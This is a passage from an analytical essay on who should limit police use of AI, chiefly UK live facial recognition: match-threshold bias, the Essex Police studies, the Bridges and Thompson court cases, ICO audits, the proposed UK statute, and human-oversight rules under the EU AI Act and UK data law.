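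The test results became public in December 2025, more than a year after chiefs first heard of the bias. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to disclose the current threshold. It is probably below 0.9, because the Home Office says the operational setting finds a true match in over 99% of searches, and the 0.9 setting did not reach that rate in the laboratory. William Webster, the government's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, responded that oversight depends on the timely publication of research. The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups.

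Pete Fussey, who reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". The chiefs might have avoided such a stark choice by keeping the higher threshold for ordinary cases and allowing a lower one, with a senior officer's approval, for the most serious crimes. Instead, they decided in private, for every force in the country, how much extra risk of suspicion Black women should bear in return for more leads.

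### The Essex study and pause

Essex Police did more to look for unfairness in its own system, although it started badly. In May 2025 the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the force's equality assessment, which relied on tests of other companies' software. The force had planned to set its threshold "at 0.6 or above", a figure from tests of NEC's algorithm, although its own algorithm came from Corsight. Police expertise is supposed to prevent this mistake. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes the error and the studies that followed.

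In the first study, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past cameras on marked police vans during live deployments in Chelmsford, and recorded how often the system recognised those on the watchlist. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that it was more likely to recognise men than women, and Black people than people from other ethnic groups. At the force's threshold of 55, on a scale of 1 to 100, it correctly identified 50.7% of people on the list. The Daily Perspective's *Algorithm Bias Halts Essex Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) puts the gap in recognition between Black people and other ethnic groups at 27%.

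This difference means that a Black person wanted by the police is more likely to be caught than a white person wanted for the same thing. It does not harm innocent passers-by. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told Wilding and Booth that the difference warranted further investigation.

Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* reports only six false matches. Four involved Black people, who made up 536 of the 2,251 observations (23.8%). If errors were equally likely for every observation, four or more of the six would involve Black people about 3% of the time. However, each actor produced many observations, so one actor's resemblance to someone on the watchlist could account for several errors. The researchers called the finding suggestive rather than conclusive.

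Essex Police stopped its deployments after it received the Cambridge results, with the last one on 26 August 2025. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, through an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force had paused before the audit began.

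A second study, by the National Physical Laboratory, was more reassuring. It used recorded footage from earlier police tests and found that the Corsight software recognised 89% of people on the list. The rate was 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, but the laboratory judged that the difference was not statistically significant. This does not prove that the system treats both groups equally, because a real difference can fail to reach significance if the sample is too small. Both studies also found that the system recognised Black men better than any other group.

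The Data Ethics Committee (2025), a county advisory body, told the force not to ignore either study and suggested that it bring the two research teams together to explain the gap between 50.7% and 89%.

The Cambridge team had suggested a threshold below 55, while the laboratory considered 55, 60 and 65 all fair. Essex Police asked Paul Taylor, the national police chief scientific adviser, whose office had helped to commission the second study. He advised against a threshold above 55, because the system would miss more offenders, and against one below 50 except in unusual circumstances. Lowering the threshold to 51 would add 1.7% to identifications and 0.23% to false alarms, and he thought this was not necessarily worthwhile. The force settled on 55, the setting it had used from the start.

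The force is also confident because the supplier told it that an update had reduced the disparity, and because its own review found no sign of unequal treatment after an alert. That review could not settle the matter, because the Cambridge study had found the disparity in who sets off an alert. The force also does not routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, so it cannot easily tell from its alerts whether the system flags some groups more often than their share of the list would predict.

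Essex Police resumed live facial recognition deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* cites a company announcement of 57 arrests and no false matches among 353,000 faces.

Essex Police deserves credit for commissioning a test that could embarrass it and for giving up the tool for months when the result was bad. The police chiefs, by contrast, had dropped their safeguard in 2024 after users complained. But Essex acted partly because of a duty from outside the profession. The force says it commissioned the studies to comply with the Equality Act, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups.

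Its arrangements also depend heavily on a few people. Jennings (2026) explains in *Equality impact assessment* that there was no nationally agreed standard for live facial recognition, so each force had to satisfy itself that its software was fair. Jennings, a detective superintendent, is also an authorising officer for the deployments he assesses.

Small errors can go unnoticed in such a system. The assessment counts 2,586,230 faces scanned over 76 deployments, while the force's website gives "more than 108,000" for the same number of deployments. The website also equates a false alert risk of "less than 0.2%" with one in 57,000, which is about 0.002%. These mistakes make the force look worse than it is, so they were probably careless. An outside body that checked the figures would have had a good chance of finding them.

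### From single cases to general policy

The argument from independence is strongest when someone could use a power to target or protect a particular person. Politicians should not choose the names on a watchlist or tell an officer to ignore an alert. A national match threshold and a rule on which offences can put someone on a watchlist are different, because nobody can use them to target a rival. An elected body could set both without directing any arrests.

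The location of cameras falls in between. A council that could send a camera van to a particular street on a particular day could use it to intimidate an opposing party's rally. The council could still set general conditions, such as evidence of recent violence in the area, and leave the police to apply them.

Officers are well placed to predict how many leads they will lose at a higher threshold, if they keep the records. But they can't determine from their expertise how many people it is acceptable to wrongly suspect for the sake of those leads. Friedman and Ponomarenko make the same argument about police methods in general.

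Defenders of the profession can reply that general rules still have operational effects. A threshold that politicians set after a scandal might hide the one match that would have identified a murderer, and the police would have to explain the failure to the victim's family. An elected body could answer much of this objection by letting a chief constable depart from the rule in an emergency and explain why afterwards, as Patten's idea of operational responsibility would require. The chief would also have to disclose the decision promptly, because a board cannot hold an inquiry into a change it doesn't know about.

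Some police leaders already want less freedom for local forces. Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, wrote the foreword to the Leapwise report and called for a national model with common professional standards. The report recommends constraints that every force must follow and a single legal framework for biometrics, according to Jacques. That would take a good deal of power from individual chief constables, but if police officers ran a national centre, the profession would still be judging its own work.

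## The case for limits set by courts and independent regulators

In Britain, judges and independent regulators are neither elected nor part of the police. Voters can't remove a judge for ruling against a popular police tool, and a regulator doesn't need arrests to show that it is doing its job.

The argument for letting courts and independent regulators set the limits starts from rights. Requiring the police to have a good reason to interfere with someone's privacy gives little protection if a majority can vote the requirement away, or if the police decide for themselves what counts as a good reason. Someone independent of both therefore has to be able to refuse them.

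Supporters also argue that overseeing police AI takes repeated tests, access to police records and staff who can interpret the results, because software is updated, thresholds change and watchlists grow. A court examines a system only when somebody sues, so supporters want a specialist regulator to audit the police continuously and the courts to enforce the law.

### Who was sought, and where

Britain's leading case is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near South Wales Police's cameras on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition the following March. He was not on a watchlist, and the police never stopped him. He sued with the support of the campaign group Liberty and lost in the High Court in 2019, but the Court of Appeal unanimously upheld much of his claim a year later.

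The case was mainly about Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Police may interfere with it only if they act "in accordance with the law" and the interference is proportionate. To meet the first condition, police need both a legal power to use cameras and public rules that are clear enough for people to foresee how the police will use it, so that the scope of that power doesn't depend on an individual officer's wishes. The more intrusive the power, the more precise the rules must be.

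The judges therefore had to decide how intrusive live facial recognition is. They compared it with two earlier cases. In one, police had kept written notes and a photograph of a man who attended protests. In the other, they had kept fingerprints and DNA from people who had not been convicted. The judges placed the cameras between the two. Officers weren't bugging anyone or taking samples, but the technology was new, it processed sensitive data automatically, and nearly everyone it scanned was of no interest to the police.

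The judges then looked for rules on whom the police could search for and where. Data protection law and the force's policies required little more than a proper policing purpose. One watchlist category covered "other persons where intelligence is required", which the judges found too subjective, and no document set criteria for choosing a location. The national Surveillance Camera Code of Practice had a statutory basis but didn't fill either gap. The judges concluded that "too much discretion is currently left to individual police officers". They called the automatic deletion of unmatched faces crucial and wanted the rules to require it.

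The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) lists two more grounds on which Bridges succeeded. The force's data protection assessment was deficient because it was based on the assumption that the cameras did not infringe Article 8. The force had also breached its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges found this breach even though they saw no clear evidence that the software was biased, so a force must check for bias before anyone has proved it. Essex Police cited the same duty when it commissioned its studies.

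Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges weighed potentially great benefits against a minor effect on one man. South Wales Police scanned about 500,000 faces in its pilot, but the judges would not add the effects on other people to the effect on Bridges. This approach makes claims against mass scanning hard to win, since each passer-by can complain only about the brief processing of their own face.

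The judges also left much to the police. They declined to apply a European ruling that required a court or independent body to review access to communications records in advance, partly because that case involved covert surveillance and these cameras were in plain view. And they said it was not their job "to design a particular set of policies" for the force.

### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

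The High Court dismissed the claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, holding that the Metropolitan Police had answered the two questions from *Bridges* well enough (Holgate and Farbey, 2026).

One claimant was Shaun Thompson, whom officers stopped near London Bridge in February 2024 after the software matched him with his brother, who was on bail. The other was Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. They sued in May 2024 over the policy then in force. The police asked for time to review it, replaced it that September and paid Thompson a settlement. The claimants changed their case to challenge the new policy.

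Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* credits the lawsuit with the change of policy, which is only partly right. The police had decided on a review in March 2024, ten weeks before the claim, although the commissioner accepted after the claim was brought that parts of the old policy were unclear. The group also says the new policy removed broad watchlist categories for victims and people at risk of harm, but narrower versions remain. For example, police can still list the victim of a serious crime if they have specific intelligence that the person is likely to be near the cameras and need to find them for the investigation or for their safety.

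The new policy allows live facial recognition at hotspots for crime or missing people, at events and important sites that need protection, and where specific intelligence points to a particular person. To find crime hotspots, the force divides London into hexagons 400 metres across. It scores each one on the number of offences over three years, the harm they did and the number of days they happened on. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command area. Officers may also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot.

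A single hexagon with a 300-metre strip around it covers about seven times the area of the hexagon alone, so a scattering of hotspots can allow the police to use cameras across most of a district. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research instructed by the claimants' solicitors, estimated that the police could use cameras in 85% of their territory, or 62% on another calculation. The police disputed his method.

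The judges refused to admit his reports. The police had chosen the top quarter, which determined how much of London the cameras could cover, and the claimants hadn't challenged that choice. The case was about whether officers could act on a whim, and the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that "the breadth of a power is not determinative". This is logically sound, because a rule can be both very clear and very broad, but it also means that winning such a case doesn't prove police restraint.

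The claimants challenged a phrase that lets police identify hotspots from "operational experience" as well as from crime data. The judges took the phrase to mean the specialist knowledge of the whole force, which they thought the public would expect officers to use. They also rejected an argument from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the national equality regulator, that the technology had become more intrusive since 2020.

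The watchlists had grown. South Wales Police had listed between 400 and 800 people at a time, while the Metropolitan Police's lists in 2023 and 2024 had roughly 10,000 to 17,000 names. Under the new policy, some people qualify for a crime hotspot list only if they are linked to a type of offence that is common in that hotspot. But the police accepted that others, including anyone wanted by the courts, need no connection to the place.

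| Issue | Bridges, 2020 | Thompson and Carlo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on whom police seek and where | Police lost | Police won |
| Proportionality | Police won | Not argued |
| Equality duty | Police lost | Not argued |
| Data protection | Police lost on the impact assessment | Not argued |
| Possible future uses | Judges declined to consider them | Judges declined to consider them |

The 2026 ruling is a disappointing precedent for anyone who distrusts the police as judges of their own powers. The Metropolitan Police wrote the policy, set the cutoff at the top quarter and decided which offences to include. The court checked that the policy set clear limits but let the force decide what they were.

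The force also kept control of the settings. It used a match threshold of 0.6 until June 2024, raised it to 0.62 on 11 July and changed it again later that month. The High Court in Bridges had already held that the legal framework did not have to specify such settings. A force could therefore change how many innocent people its cameras flagged while staying within a lawful policy.

### Late rulings on narrow questions

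Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the second case left much undecided because of how the claimants framed it. They didn't ask whether the deployments were necessary. Their concern that police might concentrate cameras in areas where ethnic minorities live was, in the judges' words, "no more than faintly asserted". The judges also noticed two watchlists of exactly the same size, which suggested that officers had reused a list at a second location. They could reach no conclusion because the claim was about the policy's wording, not how officers applied it.

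Both cases took a long time. Bridges waited nearly 32 months between his first encounter with the cameras and the appeal ruling. Thompson waited 26 months for a ruling on a policy that hadn't existed when officers stopped him. He has since said he intends to appeal.

Meanwhile, the Metropolitan Police had begun piloting another kind of camera in Croydon, south London, mounted on lampposts and other street fixtures and monitored remotely by officers. The judges declined the claimants' request to consider where permanent systems might lead, because that would be speculation. Two months later, SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that the force planned to put such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Big Brother Watch (2026) called on the force to stop until Parliament had legislated. If Parliament doesn't act first, someone will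 have to bring a third case to get the courts to consider permanent cameras.

Defenders of the courts can reply that one ruling affects many people beyond the claimant. Bridges concerned a pilot by one Welsh force, yet the Metropolitan Police's policy now has separate sections on whom officers may seek and where. In 2026, the claimants' barrister could not name a specific safeguard against arbitrary use that the policy lacked. The claimants also chose to keep that case narrow. Judges can examine discrimination and proportionality when a claimant brings the evidence, as they did in Bridges.

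Someone other than a judge has to check that the police comply with a ruling, because judges don't inspect databases after giving judgment. In 2012 the High Court found that the Metropolitan Police was unlawfully keeping custody photographs of people who had not been convicted. Fourteen years later, according to Biometric Update, an assessment at Merseyside Police found about 300,000 custody photographs overdue for deletion.

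### Limits that a legislature must write

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that state laws in Hesse and Hamburg violated the right to informational self-determination, which is a person's right to control how others use information about them. The laws let police automatically combine and analyse data from separate databases, which Hesse did with software from the American company Palantir. The court accepted such analysis in principle, but found that the laws allowed police to use it to prevent crimes without requiring sufficiently concrete signs of danger.

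The court required stronger grounds for more intrusive analysis. An analysis intrudes more if it draws on more data, includes people the police have no reason to suspect, or uses complex methods such as self-learning software. The police may run a severely intrusive analysis only when there is an identifiable danger to something as important as a person's life or liberty. A legislature can set a lower threshold if it limits the data and methods enough to make the analysis less intrusive. The court voided Hamburg's provision but let Hesse keep using its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

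The German judges, like the British ones, let others write the rules. They required the legislature to settle the essential limits, but they also set a minimum that a majority could not vote away, and the court kept the final say on whether a law met it.

British judges can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but the Act stays in force unless Parliament changes it. They have more power over a policy that the police wrote themselves, which they can find unlawful. A new statute on facial recognition would have a stronger democratic basis than a police policy, but it would also be harder to challenge.

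### Audits by the data protection regulator

Regulators can investigate without waiting for someone to bring a claim. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reports that the ICO audited five police forces and found that they followed the law inconsistently. Forces did better with live facial recognition than with retrospective searches. The ICO's recommendations included clearer records of where images came from and who received them, better training and senior oversight, and checks for accuracy and bias.

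No court had examined most of these matters, and a passer-by could hardly sue over poor records or unsuitable images she didn't know about. The audits also revealed that Essex Police had paused its cameras. The ICO says forces are willing to make changes, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they have made them.

But the regulator depends on what the police tell it. When the bias in the national database became public in December 2025, the ICO asked for "urgent clarity", which suggests that nobody had properly briefed it while police chiefs were raising and then lowering the match threshold. If the police had been required to report such findings at once, the regulator would have had a chance to object.

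Enforcement can be as slow as litigation, because its target can challenge it in court. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs from the internet for a facial recognition database. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that the company was still contesting the case in October 2026. It argued that its technology did not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. As a foreign company, Clearview disputes whether British law covers it, so a British police force would probably have fewer grounds for a challenge. But a regulator with a small budget will still hesitate to start a case that may last four years.

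### The British plan

On 4 November 2026 the government proposed a statute to replace the existing rules, which the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls "a vast patchwork system". A public consultation from December 2025 to February 2026 had found support for specific legislation. The statute would give the police and other public bodies defined powers and duties, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). It would cover facial recognition and similar technologies.

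The law would require the police to use facial recognition proportionately, guided by intelligence, and only where officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". If Parliament adopted that wording, it would rule out very little, because with more than 10,000 names on a list, an officer could honestly believe this of almost any busy street in London. The Metropolitan Police's own policy is stricter when it relies on specific intelligence, since a person on the list must be *likely* to be at the location.

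A single new body would take over and extend the work of the existing oversight bodies. It would monitor compliance, enforce standards and advise ministers on new technologies. The government would consult this body when writing a statutory code of practice, which every force would have to follow. Bridges shows that the content of the code matters more than its legal status. The earlier code also had a basis in statute, but it didn't explain who could go on a watchlist.

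The government would also require rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. This would help with a force like Essex, which initially relied on tests of other companies' software. It would not have stopped police chiefs from lowering the national database's threshold, because they already had independent results. To prevent a repeat, the law would have to make forces use the settings that passed the test or get the regulator's consent before changing them.

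If a force broke the rules, the new body could take enforcement action, which in extreme cases could end with a court injunction that stopped the force from using the technology. At least as the Home Office describes the plan, the regulator could not impose this ban itself, and a judge would have the final say. That protects forces from a regulator who oversteps. Courts can grant urgent injunctions within days, but the regulator would first have to find out about the breach and be willing to sue the police.

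Policing minister Sarah Jones said in October that the Police Reform Bill would contain the new framework. William Webster, the commissioner whose office the new body would build on, responded to the plan on 17 November. The government had not yet laid the bill before Parliament. Meanwhile, facial recognition was spreading, with £11 million from the government to triple the number of camera vans.

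### Who decides what is acceptable

Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supported the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) and called the legislation urgent. He had seen forces use live facial recognition in different ways, and thought one national framework could make them more consistent. But he said the government had not explained which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, or whether the new body would have enough money, expertise and power to audit the police.

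He also asked who would "determine the efficacy and acceptability of individual technological applications". Efficacy and acceptability need different judges. If a force wanted to add facial recognition to its officers' body cameras, as Webster expects, a regulator could test how often the software was wrong on a moving camera at night. It should be better at this than Parliament or the force. But whether people should have their faces checked whenever they speak to an officer is a question of acceptability, which technical testing can't settle.

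If the regulator decided whether to allow a major new use, critics could fairly object that nobody had elected it. Ministers could decide through the code, but they might then widen police powers with less scrutiny than a new Act would get. If the law left the decision to each force, little would change. Webster considers it essential that Parliament can add technologies to the framework later. That could give elected politicians a decision on each major new use, provided that the Act required their approval before the police began, not after a pilot had made the cameras familiar.

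Supporters of a strong regulator can reasonably argue that it would have democratic legitimacy because Parliament would create it and set its standards. An official who stopped a biased system would then be carrying out the wishes of elected politicians. This argument holds as long as the standards are specific. If the law only told police to be "proportionate", the regulator, rather than Parliament, would have to decide how many innocent people a force may scan for each arrest.

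Funding is a more ordinary problem, and Parliament can solve it. One national team of auditors would cost far less than separate teams for 43 forces, and it could commission tests from the National Physical Laboratory instead of building its own laboratory. An underfunded regulator might still be worse than none in one respect, because forces could cite it as proof that someone was checking. The ICO's audits covered five forces, and Webster's questions about resources suggest that he does not assume coverage will widen.

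## The case for letting AI advise while an officer decides

Legislatures, police chiefs and regulators have written very different rules for police AI, but most of the rules require a person to decide what to do about the software's recommendations. This safeguard lets a government adopt a tool without giving software the power to arrest anyone.

Supporters point out that people and software are good at different things. No officer could memorise a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and a tired one may look less carefully at the end of a shift than at the start. The software applies the same threshold to everyone all day, but it can use only an image. An officer can find out that a man has a brother who resembles him, which explained the match in Shaun Thompson's case.

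Green traces the appeal of this compromise to the tension Lipsky describes between officials' duty to treat everyone alike and their duty to respond to each person's circumstances. An algorithm is supposed to provide consistency, and some studies have found that algorithms make more accurate and fairer predictions than public servants. A human reviewer is supposed to add flexibility.

The officer also answers for the result. A court can question her about why she arrested someone, which it can't do with a similarity score, and her force can discipline her if she had no good reason.

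### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and places extra duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, including facial recognition and many other police tools. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, puts the main duty of human oversight on the supplier. The supplier must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, reject that output in any particular case and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it.

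These rules cover what officers are able to do, so a supplier could obey all of them and still sell a system whose users never reject a match.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a police force to choose overseers who have the competence, training and authority for the job, and to support them. The force must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and suspend it if there is reason to think it puts people's safety or rights at risk.

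Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can drop this requirement for police and border authorities where it considers a second check disproportionate. The exception removes only the second reviewer, and the other duties in Article 14 still apply, but the authorities it covers can arrest people based on a match.

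Article 14 also doesn't explain how far apart the two checks have to be to count as separate. An officer who hears that a colleague has already confirmed a match may trust the colleague instead of checking the face.

Article 26 adds rules for facial recognition after the event. If the police are looking for a particular suspect or convicted offender, they need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to court review. They can ask for it up to 48 hours late. If refused, they must stop the search and delete the data connected with it. They may never search in an untargeted way, without a link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. They must record each use in the police file and send regulators annual reports, which can leave out sensitive operational details.

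The police don't need authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if it is based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. A detective who already knew her suspect's name and wanted to find him in a week of station footage would have to apply for authorisation. She probably would not have to if she had only a picture of an unknown shoplifter and wanted a name, although searches of this kind have led to innocent people being jailed in the United States. Another part of the article would still forbid her to take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output.

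*Article 5* of the Act bans the use of AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment relies solely on profiling or on personality traits. The law firm Freshfields describes the aim as judging people on their actual behaviour. The ban exempts software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, but that assessment must already rest on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity, so an officer's signature on a risk score would not be enough.

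In Article 5 of the EU AI Act, "solely" describes the evidence used, so the police can't escape the ban just by adding a human reviewer. Adding one does change the legal position under most laws on automated decisions, where "solely" describes who decides. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only when three conditions are all met and does not outlaw crime prediction in general. A supplier might avoid the ban by adding facts about a person's conduct to a profile, but its product would then count as high-risk. A map of likely burglary hotspots also seems to fall outside the ban, because it doesn't assess any individual.

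Only the ban has applied so far, since 2 February 2025, and authorities could begin to enforce it on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The high-risk duties were due to start that same day, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for areas that include law enforcement, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and national oversight bodies.

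Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use by December 2027 comply, unless the design of those systems changes significantly. A force that installs facial recognition in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the two-person rule applies, so some forces may hurry their purchases.

An older law, the Law Enforcement Directive, already governs how police in the EU use personal data. Green notes that it restricts solely automated decisions in much the same way as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does for other organisations.

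### What British law requires

Britain used to have a similar rule. Police could not take a significant decision solely by automated means unless the law required or authorised it, according to the ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule with a more permissive one, which has been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

The new rules are in the amended *Data Protection Act 2018*. A decision is significant if it has an adverse legal effect or a similarly serious adverse effect on someone, and solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The old ban now applies only to decisions that use sensitive data, such as the biometric data in facial recognition, and these are still allowed if the person explicitly consents or if the law requires or authorises them. The section doesn't define "authorised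 by law", so it is open to argument whether the common law, which police have relied on to use facial recognition cameras, is enough.

The police may let software make other significant decisions if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Suppose software used only arrest records to choose whom officers visit at home every week. If the visits were intrusive enough to count as significant, each person on the list would have these rights.

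The police can withhold all four safeguards when necessary, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since a suspect who learned that software had flagged him might destroy evidence. But the human check then comes after the decision has taken effect, and the person best placed to point out a mistake doesn't know about it. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, complains that debates about human oversight concentrate on the professional who uses the system and neglect the person it affects, and the British exemption is a good example of what can go wrong.

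With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. They could require a minimum standard of review for every arrest that follows a match. They could also declare that a quick confirmation is sufficient, and forces would then comply with the law without their officers changing what they do. Parliament has already accepted a lower standard for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them.

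### What makes involvement meaningful

The most detailed British account of "meaningful" is the ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making). The guidance is for organisations in general, and separate provisions cover the police, but those provisions use the same wording for the definition it explains.

The ICO says a reviewer should have the authority to change the decision and enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. The reviewer should also consider the data behind the recommendation before the decision takes effect. This has to happen in every case, not just in spot checks, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Someone who designed the system or typed in the data doesn't count as a reviewer. The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee as repeatedly late.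 If a manager reviews the attendance data and then decides to issue a warning, the human involvement is meaningful.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in British public bodies, similarly requires review to be competent, more than token, and timely, meaning early enough to change the result. Neither the ICO's draft nor the AI Act's two articles on oversight specifies how long a review should take. The EU's requirement to give overseers "necessary support" might include giving them enough time, because an officer with hundreds of matches to review in a shift cannot consider each one properly, whatever her training.

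These documents also don't mention what happens to an officer who disagrees with the software. A force can give its officers full authority to reject a match and still make them reluctant to use it. Green notes that some American agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also gives officers a reason to accept recommendations if accepting takes only one click. A fairer procedure would make accepting and rejecting equally easy, and the force would not punish an officer for an honest rejection that turned out to be wrong.

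How meaningfully an officer can review a tool's advice also depends on the kind of tool. The British Act requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The ICO explains that reviewers may find a complex profile hard to explain or challenge. An officer can look at two photographs and form her own opinion, but she can check a risk score of 7 out of 10 only if she can also see the records behind it.

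According to Green, guidance from the ICO and a European advisory body suggested that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions should count as solely automated. That would be a poor test for an accurate system. More than 99% of the Metropolitan Police's live alerts in 2024–25 were correct, so a perfect reviewer would have accepted almost as many as one who accepted every alert without looking. A force could tell the two apart by occasionally adding matches it knows are wrong and counting how many its reviewers reject.

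### Five seconds and a click

Suppose a detective uploads a still from a shop's security camera, and the software suggests a man whose photograph the police already hold. She looks at the two faces for five seconds and clicks "confirm". Her colleagues arrest him that afternoon without looking for any other evidence. The table shows how the British and European rules would apply to this case if the EU's high-risk duties had already started.

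| Rule | Does the click satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| A ban on "solely" automated decisions, read literally | Yes, because a person took part |
| UK test of meaningful involvement | Only if she had the training, information and authority to reject the match, and really considered doing so |
| AI Act, design of the system | Yes, if the supplier made it possible for her to understand and reject the match |
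| AI Act, choice of overseer | Yes, if the force picked a competent, trained detective and gave her authority and support |
| AI Act, verification by two people | No, unless a second person checks separately or the law exempts the police |
| AI Act, no adverse legal decision based solely on a later biometric search | Probably not, because only the match supports the arrest |

The last answer depends on how courts read "solely". The article refers to decisions based solely on the system's output, so the more natural reading is that the police need something besides the match, and the detective added no new evidence when she agreed with it. If courts instead took "solely" to mean "with no person involved", her click would be enough.

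Five seconds may be enough for the officer to notice that the two photographs show different men, though it could never be enough to read the history behind a risk score. But the force couldn't prove what she did in that time. An ordinary log would show when she clicked, but the ICO wants a record of *how* the person was involved. A short note of the features she compared would be better evidence.

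The case would look different if it had started with a live alert. Unlike an arrest, a brief conversation in the street may not have an adverse legal effect. If it doesn't, the British rules on automated decisions do not apply to the stop, however carelessly the operator confirmed the alert.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green asked what governments meant by human oversight and whether it could do what they expected. He surveyed 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, one used in criminal justice and the other in child protection. He sorted each of the 41 by its main principle.

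Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict solely automated decisions. Green objects that software rarely decides alone in the cases that worry people most, so these laws often change nothing. Where they would apply, an agency can avoid them by adding a person who approves whatever the software suggests. Many of these laws let people ask for human review afterwards, but by then the decision may already have harmed them, and they may not know they can ask.

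Another fourteen documents emphasise human discretion. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses AI in a way that could have a serious impact. The company behind COMPAS, an American tool that scores people's risk of reoffending, advises staff to use their professional judgement and override the score where appropriate. All ten documents on risk assessments are in this group, which suggests that discretion is a popular answer to public criticism.

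The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". One of them, a Washington State law, applies this standard to high-impact government decisions that use facial recognition. Green found that none of the seven defined the word precisely, though they suggested that reviewers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, should understand it and should weigh all the relevant information.

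Britain has since moved closer to this last group by defining a "solely automated" decision as one without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's draft lists things for organisations to check, which partly addresses the complaint about vagueness but not Green's more serious objection. Drawing on experiments with algorithmic advice, Green argues that people often fail to recognise bad recommendations even when they have authority, training and explanations.

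### False reassurance and misplaced blame

If reviewers can't reliably catch errors, the promise of human review may do harm by making people comfortable with tools they would otherwise reject. Green illustrates this with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores when sentencing offenders. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required warnings with each score and left judges free to disregard the scores. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

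Green considers this reasoning circular. A score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and when it does, all the court's worries about it apply. If the court didn't trust the tool, it could have demanded a better one or forbidden its use. Instead, it relied on the judge's discretion to make an unreliable score acceptable.

Green also argues that human oversight moves the blame downwards. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, representatives of all three companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the people who used it. The police disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the police chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department used it almost exclusively to investigate Black suspects.

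Green argues that agencies can promote an algorithm's strengths while using human review to deflect criticism of its flaws. Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support jobseekers should get. When critics pointed to its limitations, the service described it as only a "second opinion" for staff to review. Green adds that even if human review worked well, the blame would still fall on the wrong people, because those in charge could point to the reviewer whenever something went wrong.

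This is a fair description of Detroit, and it should worry anyone who hears a government answer every objection to police AI with a promise that an officer will decide. When the Home Office gave a similar assurance about bias in the Police National Database, it did not explain why women and Black people should face a higher risk of false suspicion in the first place.

### What an officer can still add

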